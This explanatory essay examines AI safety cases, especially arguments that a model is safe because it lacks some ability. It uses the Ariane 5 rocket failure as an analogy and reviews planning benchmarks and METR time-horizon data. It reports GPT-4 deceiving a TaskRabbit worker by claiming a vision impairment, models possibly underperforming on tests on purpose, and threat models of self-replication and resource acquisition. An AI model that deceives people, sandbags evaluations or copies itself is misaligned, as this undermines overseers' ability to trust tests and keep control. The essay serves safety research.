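# AI safety arguments whose assumptions expire as models become more capable

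## How a safety argument depends on what a system cannot do

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) dates its formal introduction to 1965, in the British nuclear industry. The aviation, rail, petrochemical and defence industries adopted it later. Companies in such industries used to show that a product was safe mostly by following prescribed design rules. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) reports that after a series of accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, critics objected that following rules did not make companies think hard enough about how their own systems could fail. A safety case requires the developer to explain why the system is safe, and reviewers treat the system as unsafe until the argument convinces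 them. Since 2024, researchers and governments have tried to adapt the method to frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at any given time.

Every safety case makes a top-level claim. Buhl and colleagues give the example that a system has a probability below one in ten million per year of causing an event that kills 1,000 people or more. An argument divides that claim into smaller claims that together imply it. Evidence, such as test results, expert judgements or records of how the company trained the model, supports the smaller claims. The argument also has premises, or assumptions, which are claims it needs for its conclusion and takes as true, such as that nobody will steal the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or that a safeguard will withstand users who try to get round it. Buhl and colleagues want developers to write down these assumptions, the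 period for which the case is valid, and the changes to the system that would call for an updated case.

Many claims that an AI model is safe are not written out as arguments. A company reports that its model did badly on tests of some dangerous skill, and releases it. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) notes in *Safety case template for ‘inability’ arguments* that anyone who uses such tests to show that a system is safe is already implicitly arguing that it is not capable enough to do serious harm. The paper behind the template, *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024), lays out that argument claim by claim for cyberattacks, so readers can see which premises might fail for a later system.

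### Four kinds of argument

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sorts the safety arguments a developer could make into four kinds and illustrates them with reasons why a robber will not steal a diamond.

- Inability: the system could not cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting, even with every restriction removed. The robber is an infant.
- Control: the system might cause a catastrophe if left alone, but monitoring, isolation or other restrictions prevent it. The robber is in jail.
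- Trustworthiness: the system could cause serious harm but reliably behaves as its developers intend. The robber does not steal.
- Deference: AI advisers at least as credible as human decision-makers vouch for the system. The head of the security firm reports that the diamond is safe.

In "Safety Cases: How to Justify the Safety of Advanced AI Systems" (2024), Clymer et al. expect developers to rely mostly on inability arguments at first, then on control and later trustworthiness as AI systems improve, until systems and their surroundings become so complex that humans have to defer to AI advisers.

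Clymer and colleagues illustrate a lack of capability with an infant robber, but infants grow up. The diamond is safe from this robber for perhaps a few years, and then the argument will fail even if the diamond and the lock stay the same. In 2024 AISI wrote that arguments from capability tests sufficed because existing models lacked the abilities needed for certain severe risks, such as an irreversible loss of human control. Because that statement was about the models existing at the time, anyone who repeats it two years later is making a new claim about different models.

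### The inability argument, step by step

In the version that Clymer and colleagues set out, the inability argument needs six things to be true:

1. A red team (people whose job is to attack the system as an adversary would) has identified strategies by which users, or the AI system itself, could cause an unacceptable outcome if nothing restricted the system.
2. The red team has designed proxy tasks, which are safe test tasks chosen so that a system that fails them could not carry out those strategies either.
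3. The system fails the proxy tasks even after fine-tuning, that is, further training aimed at these very tasks.
4. Fine-tuning reliably brings out whatever ability the system has.
5. The system will go on failing the proxy tasks throughout the deployment window, even as it learns or as people modify it.
6. The red team is about as good at finding harmful strategies as real attackers, and as the AI system itself.

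Step 2 supplies the premise that any system able to carry out the dangerous strategy can also do the proxy task. If testers then establish that a system can't do the proxy task, it follows that it can't carry out the strategy. This inference is valid, so any mistake must lie in the premises. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) stress in *Declare and Justify* that the proxy ability must be necessary for the real thing, so a single unforeseen route to the harm that doesn't require it makes the premise false. One proxy that Clymer and colleagues list for breaking into a laboratory's servers is finding authentication weaknesses in a computer network, given a list of relevant information. A system that failed this test could still get in if it could talk an employee into handing over a password.

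Testers also have only indirect evidence that P is false, namely that the system failed when they tried to make it succeed. One good demonstration proves that a system has an ability, but a failure may mean only that the testers prompted it badly. Elicitation, the effort to bring out the most a model can do, is meant to rule out such failures, and step 4 is the premise that it has. Usually the testers do the task themselves and train the model on recordings of their work. Clymer and colleagues list several reasons this might not be enough: the model may be able to do the task by a method absent from the recordings, the training may go wrong technically, there may be too few examples, or a sufficiently advanced model might resist the training. They concede that nobody yet understands well when fine-tuning can be trusted to reveal an ability.

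Step 5 depends on the deployment window, the period for which a safety case has to hold before someone reassesses it. A developer who tests a model in March and keeps it in service until December needs the model to be incapable in December, and no test run in March can show that directly. Clymer and colleagues describe how the premise could fail. A model that learns from use might hold hundreds of conversations with biology professors and infer steps in making a weapon that it did not know before. If the developer has published the weights, anyone can train the model further for a harmful purpose. A developer can respond by forecasting how far the model's abilities will grow or by monitoring them after release. Monitoring helps only if the weights are secure and the developer can still withdraw the model.

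Steps 4 and 6 depend on the date less obviously. Testers can use only the methods available at the time, but attackers can use any method invented before the window ends. Much of what a model can do in practice comes from scaffolding, the software and prompting techniques that people put around it. Clymer and colleagues cite chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model writes out its reasoning before answering, as a scaffolding advance that made existing models considerably more capable.

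### Three ways a premise lapses

A premise lapses when it stops being true or well supported. This can happen because the model or its surroundings change, or because people learn something new about the model.

The model changes when a developer releases a successor or trains the existing version further. Its surroundings change when someone connects it to the internet, gives it tools that run code, widens its permissions, or finds a better way to prompt it. Changes in its surroundings can make the premise "this system cannot do X" false even if the weights stay the same, because the system that matters for safety includes the tools as well as the model.

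A safety argument can also lose support because of a change in knowledge, even if the system has not changed. Researchers may discover that a test measured the wrong thing, which removes the support for the premise that relied on it. The premise may even have been false from the start. Whether the system or the knowledge changed, anyone deciding whether to keep the model in service has lost a reason to believe the claim.

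When a clever prompt makes an old model succeed at a task it used to fail, this can be described as a change in the model's surroundings or as an ability that testers missed. The first description fits if the original claim was about the model as people then used it, and the second fits if the claim was about the most anyone could ever get out of it. Inability arguments need the second, stronger claim, because they are supposed to hold in any realistic setting.

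A safety argument based on what a system cannot do can fail for different reasons, and a precaution against one may do nothing about another. A company that retests every new version will notice when the model itself improves, but it will miss a tool that outsiders build for an old version unless it also follows what users are doing. Neither precaution catches a faulty test, which gives the same reassuring result every time.

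### Why a successor needs a new argument

Even if every premise in a safety case for one model is true, the case establishes nothing about the next model, most obviously because the tests in step 3 were run on the old one. Buhl and colleagues treat a safety case as an assessment of an individual system, whereas a company's safety framework applies to all of its frontier models.

Repeating the old tests on the new model does not fully solve this, because some steps in the argument that seem to be about tests or testers also depend on the model. Failing a proxy task may rule out the harm for a weak system that has only one route to it, but not for a stronger system that has several. Fine-tuning that brought out everything the old model could do may miss some of what the new one can do, and a red team that could out-think the old model may not out-think the new one. So the developer has to recheck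 every step, including those whose wording has not changed. The same problem arose with the Ariane 5 rocket, whose engineers used guidance software that they had justified for a different launcher.

Barnett and Thiergart list the further premises a developer needs to draw conclusions about a future model from an existing one. A weaker ability must reliably appear before the dangerous one to serve as a warning. The gap must be wide enough, and the tests frequent enough, for testers to catch the warning in time. The developer must also track everything that makes models more capable (computing power, data and algorithms) and forecast accurately from it. Barnett and Thiergart judge that developers cannot at present rigorously justify several of these premises, and that regulation should halt development where the justification is inadequate. That standard is severe, and some people who accept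 the premises will reject it. A developer who retests each model before release needs fewer of these premises but cannot avoid them all, because a model can act during training and between rounds of tests.

A second difficulty is that the developer is usually trying to make the premise false. Feakins and colleagues object that AI researchers have borrowed the term "safety case" while arguing mainly about a deployment window, when in other industries a safety case follows a system from design to decommissioning. They note that an aircraft engine is safe because of engineering decisions made throughout development, not because the test planes did not crash. This is a little unfair to Clymer and colleagues, who recommend that auditors keep checking whether a safety case holds and revoke certification when it fails. But an inability does differ from an engine's design, because nobody put it there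 and nobody maintains it. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) raises a related worry about Google DeepMind's published argument that one of its models could not do severe harm by covertly pursuing aims its developers did not intend. It warns that some of the underlying abilities, such as a model's awareness of its own situation, also make a product more useful, so the developer will be working to introduce them.

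In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) worked through what inheriting an argument involves, using an imagined robotics company that wanted to use an AI coding agent and started from Google DeepMind's argument. One inherited premise had no numbers attached, and no measurement bore on it. They withdrew it, reasoning that an argument that cannot fail gives no support, but left it in the document as a record. They then tied the replacement claim to a particular model version, scaffold and set of permissions. If any of these changes, the agent may propose code but may not add it to the product until the agent passes the evaluations again. Their top claim covers three months, including any updates in that time, so the company has to keep the claim current throughout and cannot assume that nothing will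 change. The example is a paper exercise, with most of the evidence still to be gathered, so it shows how a company could write such a claim, but not that any company can satisfy it.

### Margin of safety

The usual protection against growth in ability is a margin of safety, the gap between what a system has been shown to do and the level at which it would be dangerous. Clymer and colleagues suggest measuring this gap by testing the system on easier versions or parts of the dangerous task. If a system can complete only a simplified exercise, and a real attack is several levels harder, those levels are the margin.

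The margin has to cover two things at once: whatever the testers failed to bring out, and whatever the system gains before the next assessment. Let *c* be the level that testers observed, *d* the dangerous level, *e* the amount by which the testers may have underestimated the system, and *g(t)* the gain after time *t*. The argument holds while

*c* + *e* + *g(t)* < *d*.

As a hypothetical example, if the margin *d* − *c* equals a year of progress at the current pace, and testers may have underestimated the system by four months of progress, the deployment window should not exceed eight months. If progress speeds up, the window shrinks. Buhl and colleagues include a similar buffer in their sample safety case, allowing for a year of expected gains from scaffolding and prompting and for a certain amount of further training. Once the system has used up the buffer, the developer must prepare a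 new case.

Confidence in an inability argument should decline well before test results reach the danger threshold. AISI argues that small doubts begin to matter as results approach it. The tests may not measure the real ability, the threshold may be in the wrong place, or the model may be underperforming on purpose. Far below the threshold, the conclusion would survive modest errors of all three kinds. An inability argument can therefore lapse while its conclusion is still true, because the evidence no longer leaves room for error.

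Clymer and colleagues rate arguments from dangerous-capability tests "strong" on maximum strength but "weak" on scalability. The first rating means that, given a wide margin, such an argument could by itself bring the risk of catastrophe to an acceptable level. Scalability measures how capable a system the argument can still cover. To earn the next grade up, the argument would have to work for AI systems able to automate at least half of all cognitive work, weighted by economic value, in at least one of the ten largest economies. Such a system would probably also have some of the dangerous abilities, such as earning enough money on the internet to keep copies of itself running. General usefulness and dangerous ability overlap too much for a developer to keep increasing the first while relying on the absence of the second.

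Buhl and colleagues also expect inability arguments to lose their central place if capabilities keep advancing. Other kinds of safety argument still rely on premises about what a system cannot do. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025) notes that control arguments also need the system's abilities to lie below some threshold. They assume that the system cannot devise better attacks than a red team can, which becomes hard to defend once the system is comparable to human experts. Similarly, AISI observes that a developer who relies on safeguards against misuse still has to argue that the model is not capable enough to cause harm intentionally.

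## Ariane 5: guidance software reused outside the range it was justified for

Engineers relied on claims about what a system cannot do long before anyone tested AI models for dangerous skills. The European rocket Ariane 5 failed on its first flight because its guidance software depended on one such claim, that a particular number would never exceed a certain size. Engineers had made the claim for Ariane 4, where it was true. Ariane 5 used almost the same guidance unit but gained horizontal speed much faster, which pushed the number past its limit.

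Ariane 5 Flight 501 took off from Kourou in French Guiana on 4 June 1996, carrying four satellites for studying how the Sun and the Earth interact, according to the European Space Agency's first notice, *Flight 501 failure* (ESA, 1996). About 40 seconds into the flight sequence, the rocket swerved, broke up and exploded. ESA and the French space agency CNES appointed an independent Inquiry Board under the mathematician Jacques-Louis Lions, which published its findings in *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (Lions, 1996) about six weeks after the accident. *The Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (Le Lann, 1996), a separate analysis from the French computing institute INRIA, put the loss at 1.9 billion francs (about $370 million) and a year's delay to the programme.

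### How the flight failed

Ariane 5 had two inertial reference systems, each with gyroscopes, accelerometers and its own computer, to work out which way the rocket was pointing and how it was moving. The main on-board computer used this information to steer by swivelling the engine nozzles. The two units had identical hardware and software. One was active, and the other ran alongside it so that the main computer could switch over at once if the active unit reported a fault. The Board found that their design was practically the same as that of the unit then flying on Ariane 4, particularly the software.

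The unit calculated a value called the horizontal bias, which is related to the rocket's horizontal velocity. The software converted this value from a 64-bit floating-point number to a 16-bit signed integer, which can't exceed 32,767. The value passed that limit 36.7 seconds after the command to ignite the main engine, or about 30 seconds after lift-off. The code did not protect this conversion, so the error shut down the computer in the backup unit. The active unit shut down for the same reason about 0.05 seconds later.

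The main computer now had no working unit to switch to. As the active unit failed, it sent a diagnostic pattern, which the main computer used as flight data. The computer swung the nozzles to their extreme positions to correct a deviation that had not occurred. The rocket turned until it met the air at an angle of more than 20 degrees, began to break up at about 39 seconds, and triggered its self-destruct system.

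Searchers found both inertial units, and the contents of their memories confirmed the sequence of events. Investigators also reproduced the failure on the ground by running the unit's software with the actual trajectory from the flight. People later disagreed about which mistake was the important one, but nobody seriously contested these technical facts.

### The argument for leaving the conversion unprotected

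The designers deliberately left the conversion unprotected. They had set a target of at most 80% for the load on the unit's computer, and protecting every conversion would have added to that load. They therefore analysed every operation that could cause this kind of error and found seven variables at risk. They protected four. They left the other three unprotected, including the horizontal bias, because they judged that each was either physically limited or had a large margin of safety.

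Written out as a safety argument, the reasoning went roughly like this:

1. An unprotected conversion does harm only if the value is too large for the 16-bit format.
2. The horizontal bias cannot become that large in flight.
3. So the designers can leave this conversion unprotected and save the computing capacity.

Step 1 is about the software and stays true wherever someone installs the unit. Whether step 2 is true depends on how the rocket flies, even though the step concerns a variable in the code. Similarly, an inability argument about an AI model can depend on the tools that people connect to it.

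Step 2 was true on Ariane 4. The Board found that in the first 40 seconds of an Ariane 4 flight the horizontal bias cannot reach the limit, with adequate margin. It is less clear how well this had been established. *Design by Contract* (Jézéquel and Meyer, 1997), a short article for software engineers, states without qualification that the analysis was right for the Ariane 4 trajectory. But the Board found no evidence that the designers had used any trajectory data to analyse the unprotected variables, and concluded that they had not fully understood which values the horizontal bias could take after lift-off (Lions). The premise was therefore less well supported than its truth suggests. Each successful Ariane 4 launch seemed to confirm it, but those launches were evidence only about the speeds that Ariane 4 reached.

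Ariane 5 builds up horizontal velocity five times faster than Ariane 4. If the horizontal bias grows in proportion to that velocity, any margin smaller than fivefold on Ariane 4 would have disappeared on Ariane 5. The designers' "large margin" was large for Ariane 4, but their reasoning did not give its size, so a later engineer could not tell how much change it allowed.

### Why the calculation was still running

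The software that failed served no purpose at that point in the flight. The alignment function, which prepares the unit for launch, calculates the horizontal bias. It finds the vertical from gravity and north from the Earth's rotation, and it assumes that the rocket is standing still in a known place. Once the rocket moves, the function treats the movement as sensor error, and its results are meaningless.

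On earlier Ariane rockets, the alignment function kept running after the inertial units entered flight mode so that the launch team could recover from a late halt in the countdown. On Ariane 4, flight mode began nine seconds before ignition, and events that took hours to reset began five seconds before ignition. If the team halted the countdown between those two moments, the units could resume without a fresh alignment of 45 minutes or more, and the team might still catch a short launch window. The designers let the function run for 50 seconds after flight mode began because ground equipment needed that long to take back full control. The launch team used this feature once, in 1989.

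Ariane 5 has a different preparation sequence and doesn't need the feature, but the programme kept it "for commonality reasons". The Board presumed this was because people thought it unwise to change software that worked well on Ariane 4. Flight mode on Ariane 5 began three seconds before ignition, so the function would have stopped about 47 seconds after ignition. The overflow happened about ten seconds earlier.

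The reluctance to change working software was reasonable, since people who change software can introduce as many errors as they make changes (Nuseibeh 1997, *Ariane 5*). But the programme treated leaving the code unchanged as the cautious option without considering whether the code's inputs had changed.

### The backup rested on the same premise

The designers had included a backup unit, but it and the active unit failed within a twentieth of a second of each other. If a unit detected any software error, the specification required it to report the fault, save a record of it and shut down its processor. Shutting down makes sense if the cause is a random hardware fault, because the other unit is then almost certainly healthy. Lions attributes the rule to a culture within the Ariane programme of addressing only random hardware failures.

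The second unit did not protect against a design error. Both units ran the same program and measured the same motion, so they calculated nearly the same horizontal bias and stopped at nearly the same moment. The Board remarked that the shutdown rule had switched off two units that were still healthy and could have kept supplying their best estimates of the rocket's attitude. Restarting them in flight was not feasible because the attitude is too hard to recalculate after a shutdown.

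Le Lann presses this point harder than the Board did. The usual calculation for a system with backups assumes that at most a certain number of units will fail during a mission. He argues that this assumption makes sense only if somebody has proved that the units share no design fault, or if their designs differ enough that one fault won't disable them all. Otherwise, a single design fault disables every copy, however many there are. He concedes that a third or fourth identical unit would not have saved the flight.

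### Missed chances to recheck

The project had several chances to compare the old premise with the new rocket. The earliest was the specification of the inertial unit for Ariane 5. The project partners agreed to leave out Ariane 5's trajectory data, and the specification also omitted the operating limits that resulted from the unit's design.

The agreement also shaped the tests. Engineers tested the unit against heat, vibration and other environmental stresses beyond the levels they expected on Ariane 5, but no one tested it with Ariane 5's countdown, flight sequence and trajectory. No test bench on the ground can reproduce a launcher's large accelerations, but engineers could have fed the unit simulated accelerometer signals while a turntable rotated it. The Board concluded that such a test would have exposed the failure.

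Another opportunity arose at the facility where engineers simulated whole flights. The original plan was to include the real inertial units in these simulations and feed them artificial signals. In 1992 the project changed the plan and replaced the units with software models. It gave four reasons:

- The units should count as fully qualified from their own tests.
- The electronics that generated the test signals were not precise enough to check the navigation software.
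- Engineers could simulate failures only with a model, not with real equipment.
- The unit worked in steps of one millisecond and the simulation in steps of six, which complicated the connection.

The Board accepted that these arguments were technically valid, but objected that a whole-system simulation is also supposed to check that the system suits its particular use. It saw "a definite risk" in assuming that separate tests, or earlier service on Ariane 4, had validated the unit for Ariane 5. The facility simulated the Ariane 5 trajectory many times, including degraded versions of it, but never with the real unit, which was tested separately without that trajectory.

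The last safeguard was the review process, which covered all levels of the programme, involved the major partners and outside experts, and dealt with thousands of problems. Partners at several contractual levels had agreed to leave three variables unprotected. However, the Board found no direct reference to the justification for this decision in the source code, and the project had so much documentation that the assumption was "essentially obscured, though not deliberately, from any external review". The reviewers did not fully analyse the limits of the alignment software or notice that the tests could not reveal them. The Board acknowledged that errors of this type are hard to detect but still counted the review process as a contributory factor.

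### What the Board recommended

Some of the Board's fourteen recommendations address the specific fault. They call for switching off the alignment function immediately after lift-off and never letting a sensor stop sending its best available data. Others address how an assumption could pass from one rocket to the next without anyone noticing.

The Board thought that every mission-critical device should come with a mandatory declaration of its operating restrictions, including those that no customer asked for but that follow from its design. Such a declaration would have stated the largest horizontal bias the unit could handle, which someone could have compared with the Ariane 5 trajectory. For software already in use, the Board told the programme to identify all the implicit assumptions in the code and its justification documents about the values supplied by the equipment, and to check them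 against the restrictions on use. It also asked for trajectory data in specifications and test requirements.

Justification documents, which record why the designers believed a choice was safe, were to get the same attention as the code, and the programme was to find better ways to keep the two consistent. Reviews were to include people from outside the project and to examine the substance of the arguments, not only whether each verification had been done. The Ariane 5 designers had analysed the risk of overflow, so a reviewer who checked only whether that analysis had been done would have found nothing missing.

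The Board also wanted software to be assumed faulty until the best accepted methods could demonstrate that it was correct, whereas the programme had assumed it was correct until shown to be at fault. A safety case similarly places the burden of proof on those who claim a system is safe. Under this rule, the unit would have needed a new demonstration for Ariane 5 despite years of successful Ariane 4 flights.

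In its public response, *Ariane 501* (1996), ESA promised to act in line with all the recommendations. It committed to switching off or blocking the alignment function after lift-off, keeping the unit's processor running after a fault, and running real trajectories on the unit's electronics. The second Ariane 5 flew 16 months after the first, according to FlightGlobal's *Success of Ariane 5 buoys Europe despite low orbit*.

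### Would a written precondition have caught the error?

Jézéquel and Meyer drew a simpler lesson than the Board. Meyer's company sold tools for Eiffel, a programming language that supports his method, Design by Contract. Programmers using the method write into each component what its callers must guarantee, known as a precondition, and what the component guarantees in return. The conversion routine would then have begun with a line requiring the horizontal bias to be no larger than a named maximum. Instead, they wrote, the limit was recorded in an obscure part of a document and nowhere in the code. They therefore called the accident a "reuse specification error".

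Jézéquel and Meyer concluded that Design by Contract, a method in which programmers write a component's preconditions into its code, would probably have prevented the crash. Programmers can switch on automatic checks of those preconditions during testing, which might have revealed the error. Jézéquel and Meyer put more weight on human inspection. They argued that a quality-assurance team would have checked whether all software using the component met its preconditions, and would have seen at once that the Ariane 5 software did not.

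Ken Garlington, who had developed flight-control software for military aircraft, disagreed in *Critique of "Put it in the contract"* (1997). He first criticized the sample precondition. It applies to a conversion from one integer to another, but the error occurred in converting a floating-point number to an integer, so the software would have failed before it reached the check. The precondition also sets no lower bound, so it would let through a negative number whose magnitude is too large for the 16-bit format. These flaws are easy to repair and don't refute the method by themselves, but they show how easily a programmer can write the wrong condition, even with the accident report to hand.

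His more serious objection is that people might not have written the precondition, or caught the fault by reviewing it. The designers thought an overflow improbable, so they might have left the precondition out. To check it, reviewers would have had to work out the range of the horizontal bias on Ariane 5, and the project had deliberately left the necessary trajectory data out of the specification. A reviewer with many conditions to check would probably not have challenged a decision that all the partners had accepted. Garlington also noted that an integrated system test would have exposed the fault without any change to the code. But the project had decided against that test in 1992, so his remedy also requires someone to have made a different decision.

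Robert Dewar, an advocate of Ada, the programming language in which the failed code was written, thought that almost any additional care at this point would have avoided the crash, and found the claim for Eiffel unconvincing. Jézéquel published Dewar's comment next to his own reply to Garlington. In the reply he conceded that contracts are neither sufficient nor strictly necessary, but wrote that it is necessary to check a component's specification before reusing it in a new context. He added that both sides broadly agreed that the engineers had relied on an assumption that had once been true but no longer was.

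In the online discussion *Interresting thread in comp.lang.eiffel*, Meyer (2000) defended a version of the original claim. He argued that a culture of contracts obliges engineers to ask about a component's conditions of use before they reuse it, and that this question would most likely have revealed the problem even if the rest of the process was imperfect. David Gillon replied that the project had reused a complete piece of equipment, not a software routine, on the assumption that the Ariane 4 requirements still applied. He argued that people who believe a contract hasn't changed see no need to reassess it.

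Gillon's reply seems to identify the weak point of the proposal. A written precondition gives the component's limit, but the new range must also be known, and someone has to think the comparison is worth making. Writing the limit into the component helps most with this last requirement, because the limit is harder to overlook there than in a distant document, but it can't supply the missing trajectory.

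Le Lann had already argued that the failure came from poor systems engineering and that looking for a programming remedy was a mistake. The possible values of the horizontal bias depend on the rocket's horizontal velocity, which a programmer can't be expected to guess. The flight would have failed in the same way if a hardware chip had done the conversion with the same limited storage. Under a rigorous method, someone would have asked a flight engineer for Ariane 5's range of horizontal velocity and worked out the storage needed. Le Lann did not blame the system engineers for working without such a method, because methods of that kind had only recently emerged.

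Le Lann objected to the Board's description of the cause as "specification and design errors in the software". His objection is fair to the programmers, who did what the specification required, but less fair to the Board. Besides its advice on software, the Board called for trajectory data in the specifications, complete simulations with real equipment, and clearer authority and responsibility among the partners. These are largely the measures one would expect from someone who accepted his diagnosis.

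Nuseibeh also argues that the decision not to protect the variable was correct when the designers made it and became wrong when the requirements changed. He calls this a failure of risk management, because no one reviewed a risky decision as the project evolved. On his account, it would be a mistake to look only for the person who got the original decision wrong.

### The general pattern

The accident combined four conditions, and the later cases can be compared with it on each of them:

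1. The premise was true in the range where people first relied on it, so experience kept supporting it.
2. The record of the premise was poor. The people who reused the unit could not easily see that they were relying on it, or where it would stop holding.
3. Nobody tested the premise in the new range.
4. The backup depended on the same premise, so it failed together with the thing it was supposed to back up.

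Another Ariane 5 went off course in January 2018 after a similar error, this time in the mission data rather than the software. ESA's *Action plan approved for next Ariane 5 launches* (2018) traced the deviation to the direction setting given to both inertial units, which was the usual 90 degrees for missions of that kind when this mission needed 70. Arianespace (2018), which operated the launcher, reported that the standard quality checks had missed the error. As in the earlier failure, a value that suited previous flights did not suit the new one, and both units shared it.

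The engineers of 1996 had an easier task than AI developers in one respect. Ariane 5's trajectory was available before the flight, and simulators were already using it. From that trajectory and the 16-bit limit, an engineer could have calculated that the horizontal bias would overflow. An AI developer can follow the Board's advice and write down the level of ability at which a premise fails, but it can't calculate whether the next model will pass that level. It can only forecast the model's abilities before training and test them afterward.

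## The claim that models cannot plan or sustain long tasks

Researchers who tested language models (AI systems such as GPT-4 and Claude that learn to continue text) in 2022 and 2023 found that they planned badly. The finding lends itself to a safety argument:

1. To do serious harm by itself, an AI system would have to carry out many steps that depend on one another, such as getting money, renting servers and copying itself onto them before anyone stops it.
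2. Language models can't work out such a sequence of steps or stick to it.
3. So a language model can't do serious harm by itself, even if it somehow came to have a harmful goal.

The argument doesn't cover people who do the planning themselves and ask a model for help with single steps. For a model acting alone, it is a reasonable inability argument, and it depends on the claim that models cannot plan or sustain long tasks. The main early evidence for that claim came from academic planning tests and from tests that an outside group ran on GPT-4 before its release.

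### The planning tests

Subbarao Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University thought that most claims about planning by language models rested on everyday tasks, where a model may only be recalling how people usually do things. So *PlanBench* (Valmeekam, Olmo et al., 2022) took its problems from a competition for planning software. In Blocksworld, the simpler of its two settings, a hand moves coloured blocks on a table one at a time and can't lift a block that has another on top. The prompt states these rules, gives one solved example, and sets a new starting position and goal. The model has to write out every move, and a program checks whether the moves are legal and reach the goal.

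GPT-4, added about a year after the first version, solved 206 of 600 problems (34.3%). InstructGPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model, solved 41 (6.8%). When given a list of legal moves and asked what the blocks would look like afterwards, GPT-4 was right 31.8% of the time. The benchmark also has versions that replace the words for blocks and moves with misleading words or random strings. Ordinary planning software does equally well on these, so a model that does worse on them was probably relying on familiar words.

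Valmeekam and colleagues concluded that language models were "as of right now" ineffective at this kind of reasoning, and offered the benchmark as a way to measure progress. Their own results included a fivefold improvement from one OpenAI model to the next.

In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, the first of its reasoning models, which work through a long chain of reasoning before they answer. The same group tested it within weeks in *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati, 2024). It solved 97.8% of the ordinary Blocksworld problems and 52.8% of those with misleading names, on which no earlier language model had reached 5%. On larger problems that needed at least 20 moves, it solved about 24%. GPT-4's 34% no longer showed what language models could do, although o1-preview was clearly not a dependable planner either.

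PlanBench was also a poor proxy for the dangerous tasks in the safety argument, even in 2023, because a model could fail the benchmark and still complete them. Models had to write a whole plan without trying any of it, whereas a model that controls a computer can take a step, read the error message and try something else.

### Could GPT-4 copy itself?

The pre-release tests came closer to the harm in question. OpenAI gave early access to the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit whose evaluations, according to Anthropic's *Red teaming and model evaluations*, looked at whether a model could accumulate resources, copy itself and become hard to shut down. (Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had its own systems tested too.)

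The *GPT-4 System Card* (OpenAI, 2023) describes the GPT-4 tests, in which ARC put the model in a simple program that let it run code, reason in writing and delegate work to copies of itself. ARC wanted to know whether this program, starting on a rented server with a little money, could earn more, set up further copies and protect itself. ARC tested parts of this, such as phishing a particular person, installing a language model on a new server, and hiring people online for small jobs. In the best-known episode, the model asked a worker on TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep out bots, and claimed to have a vision impairment when the worker asked whether it was a robot.

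In preliminary experiments, ARC found GPT-4 ineffective at replicating itself. OpenAI noted that ARC could not fine-tune the model for these tasks and did not have the final version, which was better at some of the things that had held earlier versions back. OpenAI wrote that a reliable judgement would need tests without these limits. ARC's account, *Update on ARC's recent eval efforts* (2023), added that the models could fully or mostly complete many of the relevant subtasks.

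The tests therefore showed only that an early version of GPT-4, without special training and running in one simple program, didn't complete the whole project. They didn't show that GPT-4 can't copy itself, or that language models in general can't, and the partial successes were a reason to doubt both claims. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) points out that a system that narrowly fails every component of a dangerous task may look safe and still pick up the missing skill from what it reads while working.

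### How METR measures a time horizon

ARC's evaluation team later became METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a separate non-profit. Its best-known measurement is the time horizon, which is the length of task that a model completes at a given success rate, usually 50%. Task length is measured by how long the task takes a skilled human.

METR starts with software tasks that a program can grade. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that METR combined three collections of tasks because no single one was easy enough for the oldest models and hard enough for the newest. The shortest tasks take a software developer a second, and the longest are research problems on which most experts can make progress in eight hours. Human testers do the tasks first and get extra pay for speed or success. The emptysqua.re post *Review measuring AI ability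 to complete long software tasks* reports that testers fail if they give up, submit a wrong answer or run past eight hours, and that METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times. Models then attempt the same tasks with no time limit.

METR fits a logistic curve to each model's results, which one can write as

*p(t)* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*)

Here *t* is how long the task takes a person, *p(t)* is the model's chance of completing it, and *β* sets how quickly that chance falls as tasks get longer. At *t* = *h* the chance is 50%, so *h* is the 50% horizon. It measures the difficulty of the work, and the model may finish in far less time. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* repeats Anthropic's statement that Claude built an app over more than 30 hours without help, but that figure is the model's running time, so it doesn't belong on METR's scale.

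| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | about 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 2026 | at least 16 hours |

The values for GPT-4 and GPT-5 come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), and the one for Mythos Preview comes from the chart METR updated in May. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives the other two. In March 2026 METR revised its modelling, which lowered the estimates for recent models by up to 20%. Its estimate for Opus 4.6 fell from 14.5 hours in February to about 12 by early April. Even if GPT-5's estimate fell by the full 20%, it would still be about 170 minutes, nearly fifty times GPT-4's.

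Fithian (2026) makes a larger correction to how people read the trend in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. METR's curve assumes that difficulty for an AI rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Fithian dropped that assumption, refitted the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks, and found that tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI systems. A modest improvement can therefore take a model from 3 minutes to 30, while going from 30 minutes to 5 hours takes a much bigger one. This makes the early part of the climb from GPT-4 less impressive than it looks. But most of the rise since o1 is beyond 30 minutes, where Fithian found the relation close to linear, so his correction doesn't support the claim that models can't sustain long tasks.

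The 2023 tests of self-copying evaluated a model with a time horizon of a few minutes, so they give very little reassurance about a model with a horizon of a working day or more.

### Planning inside the model

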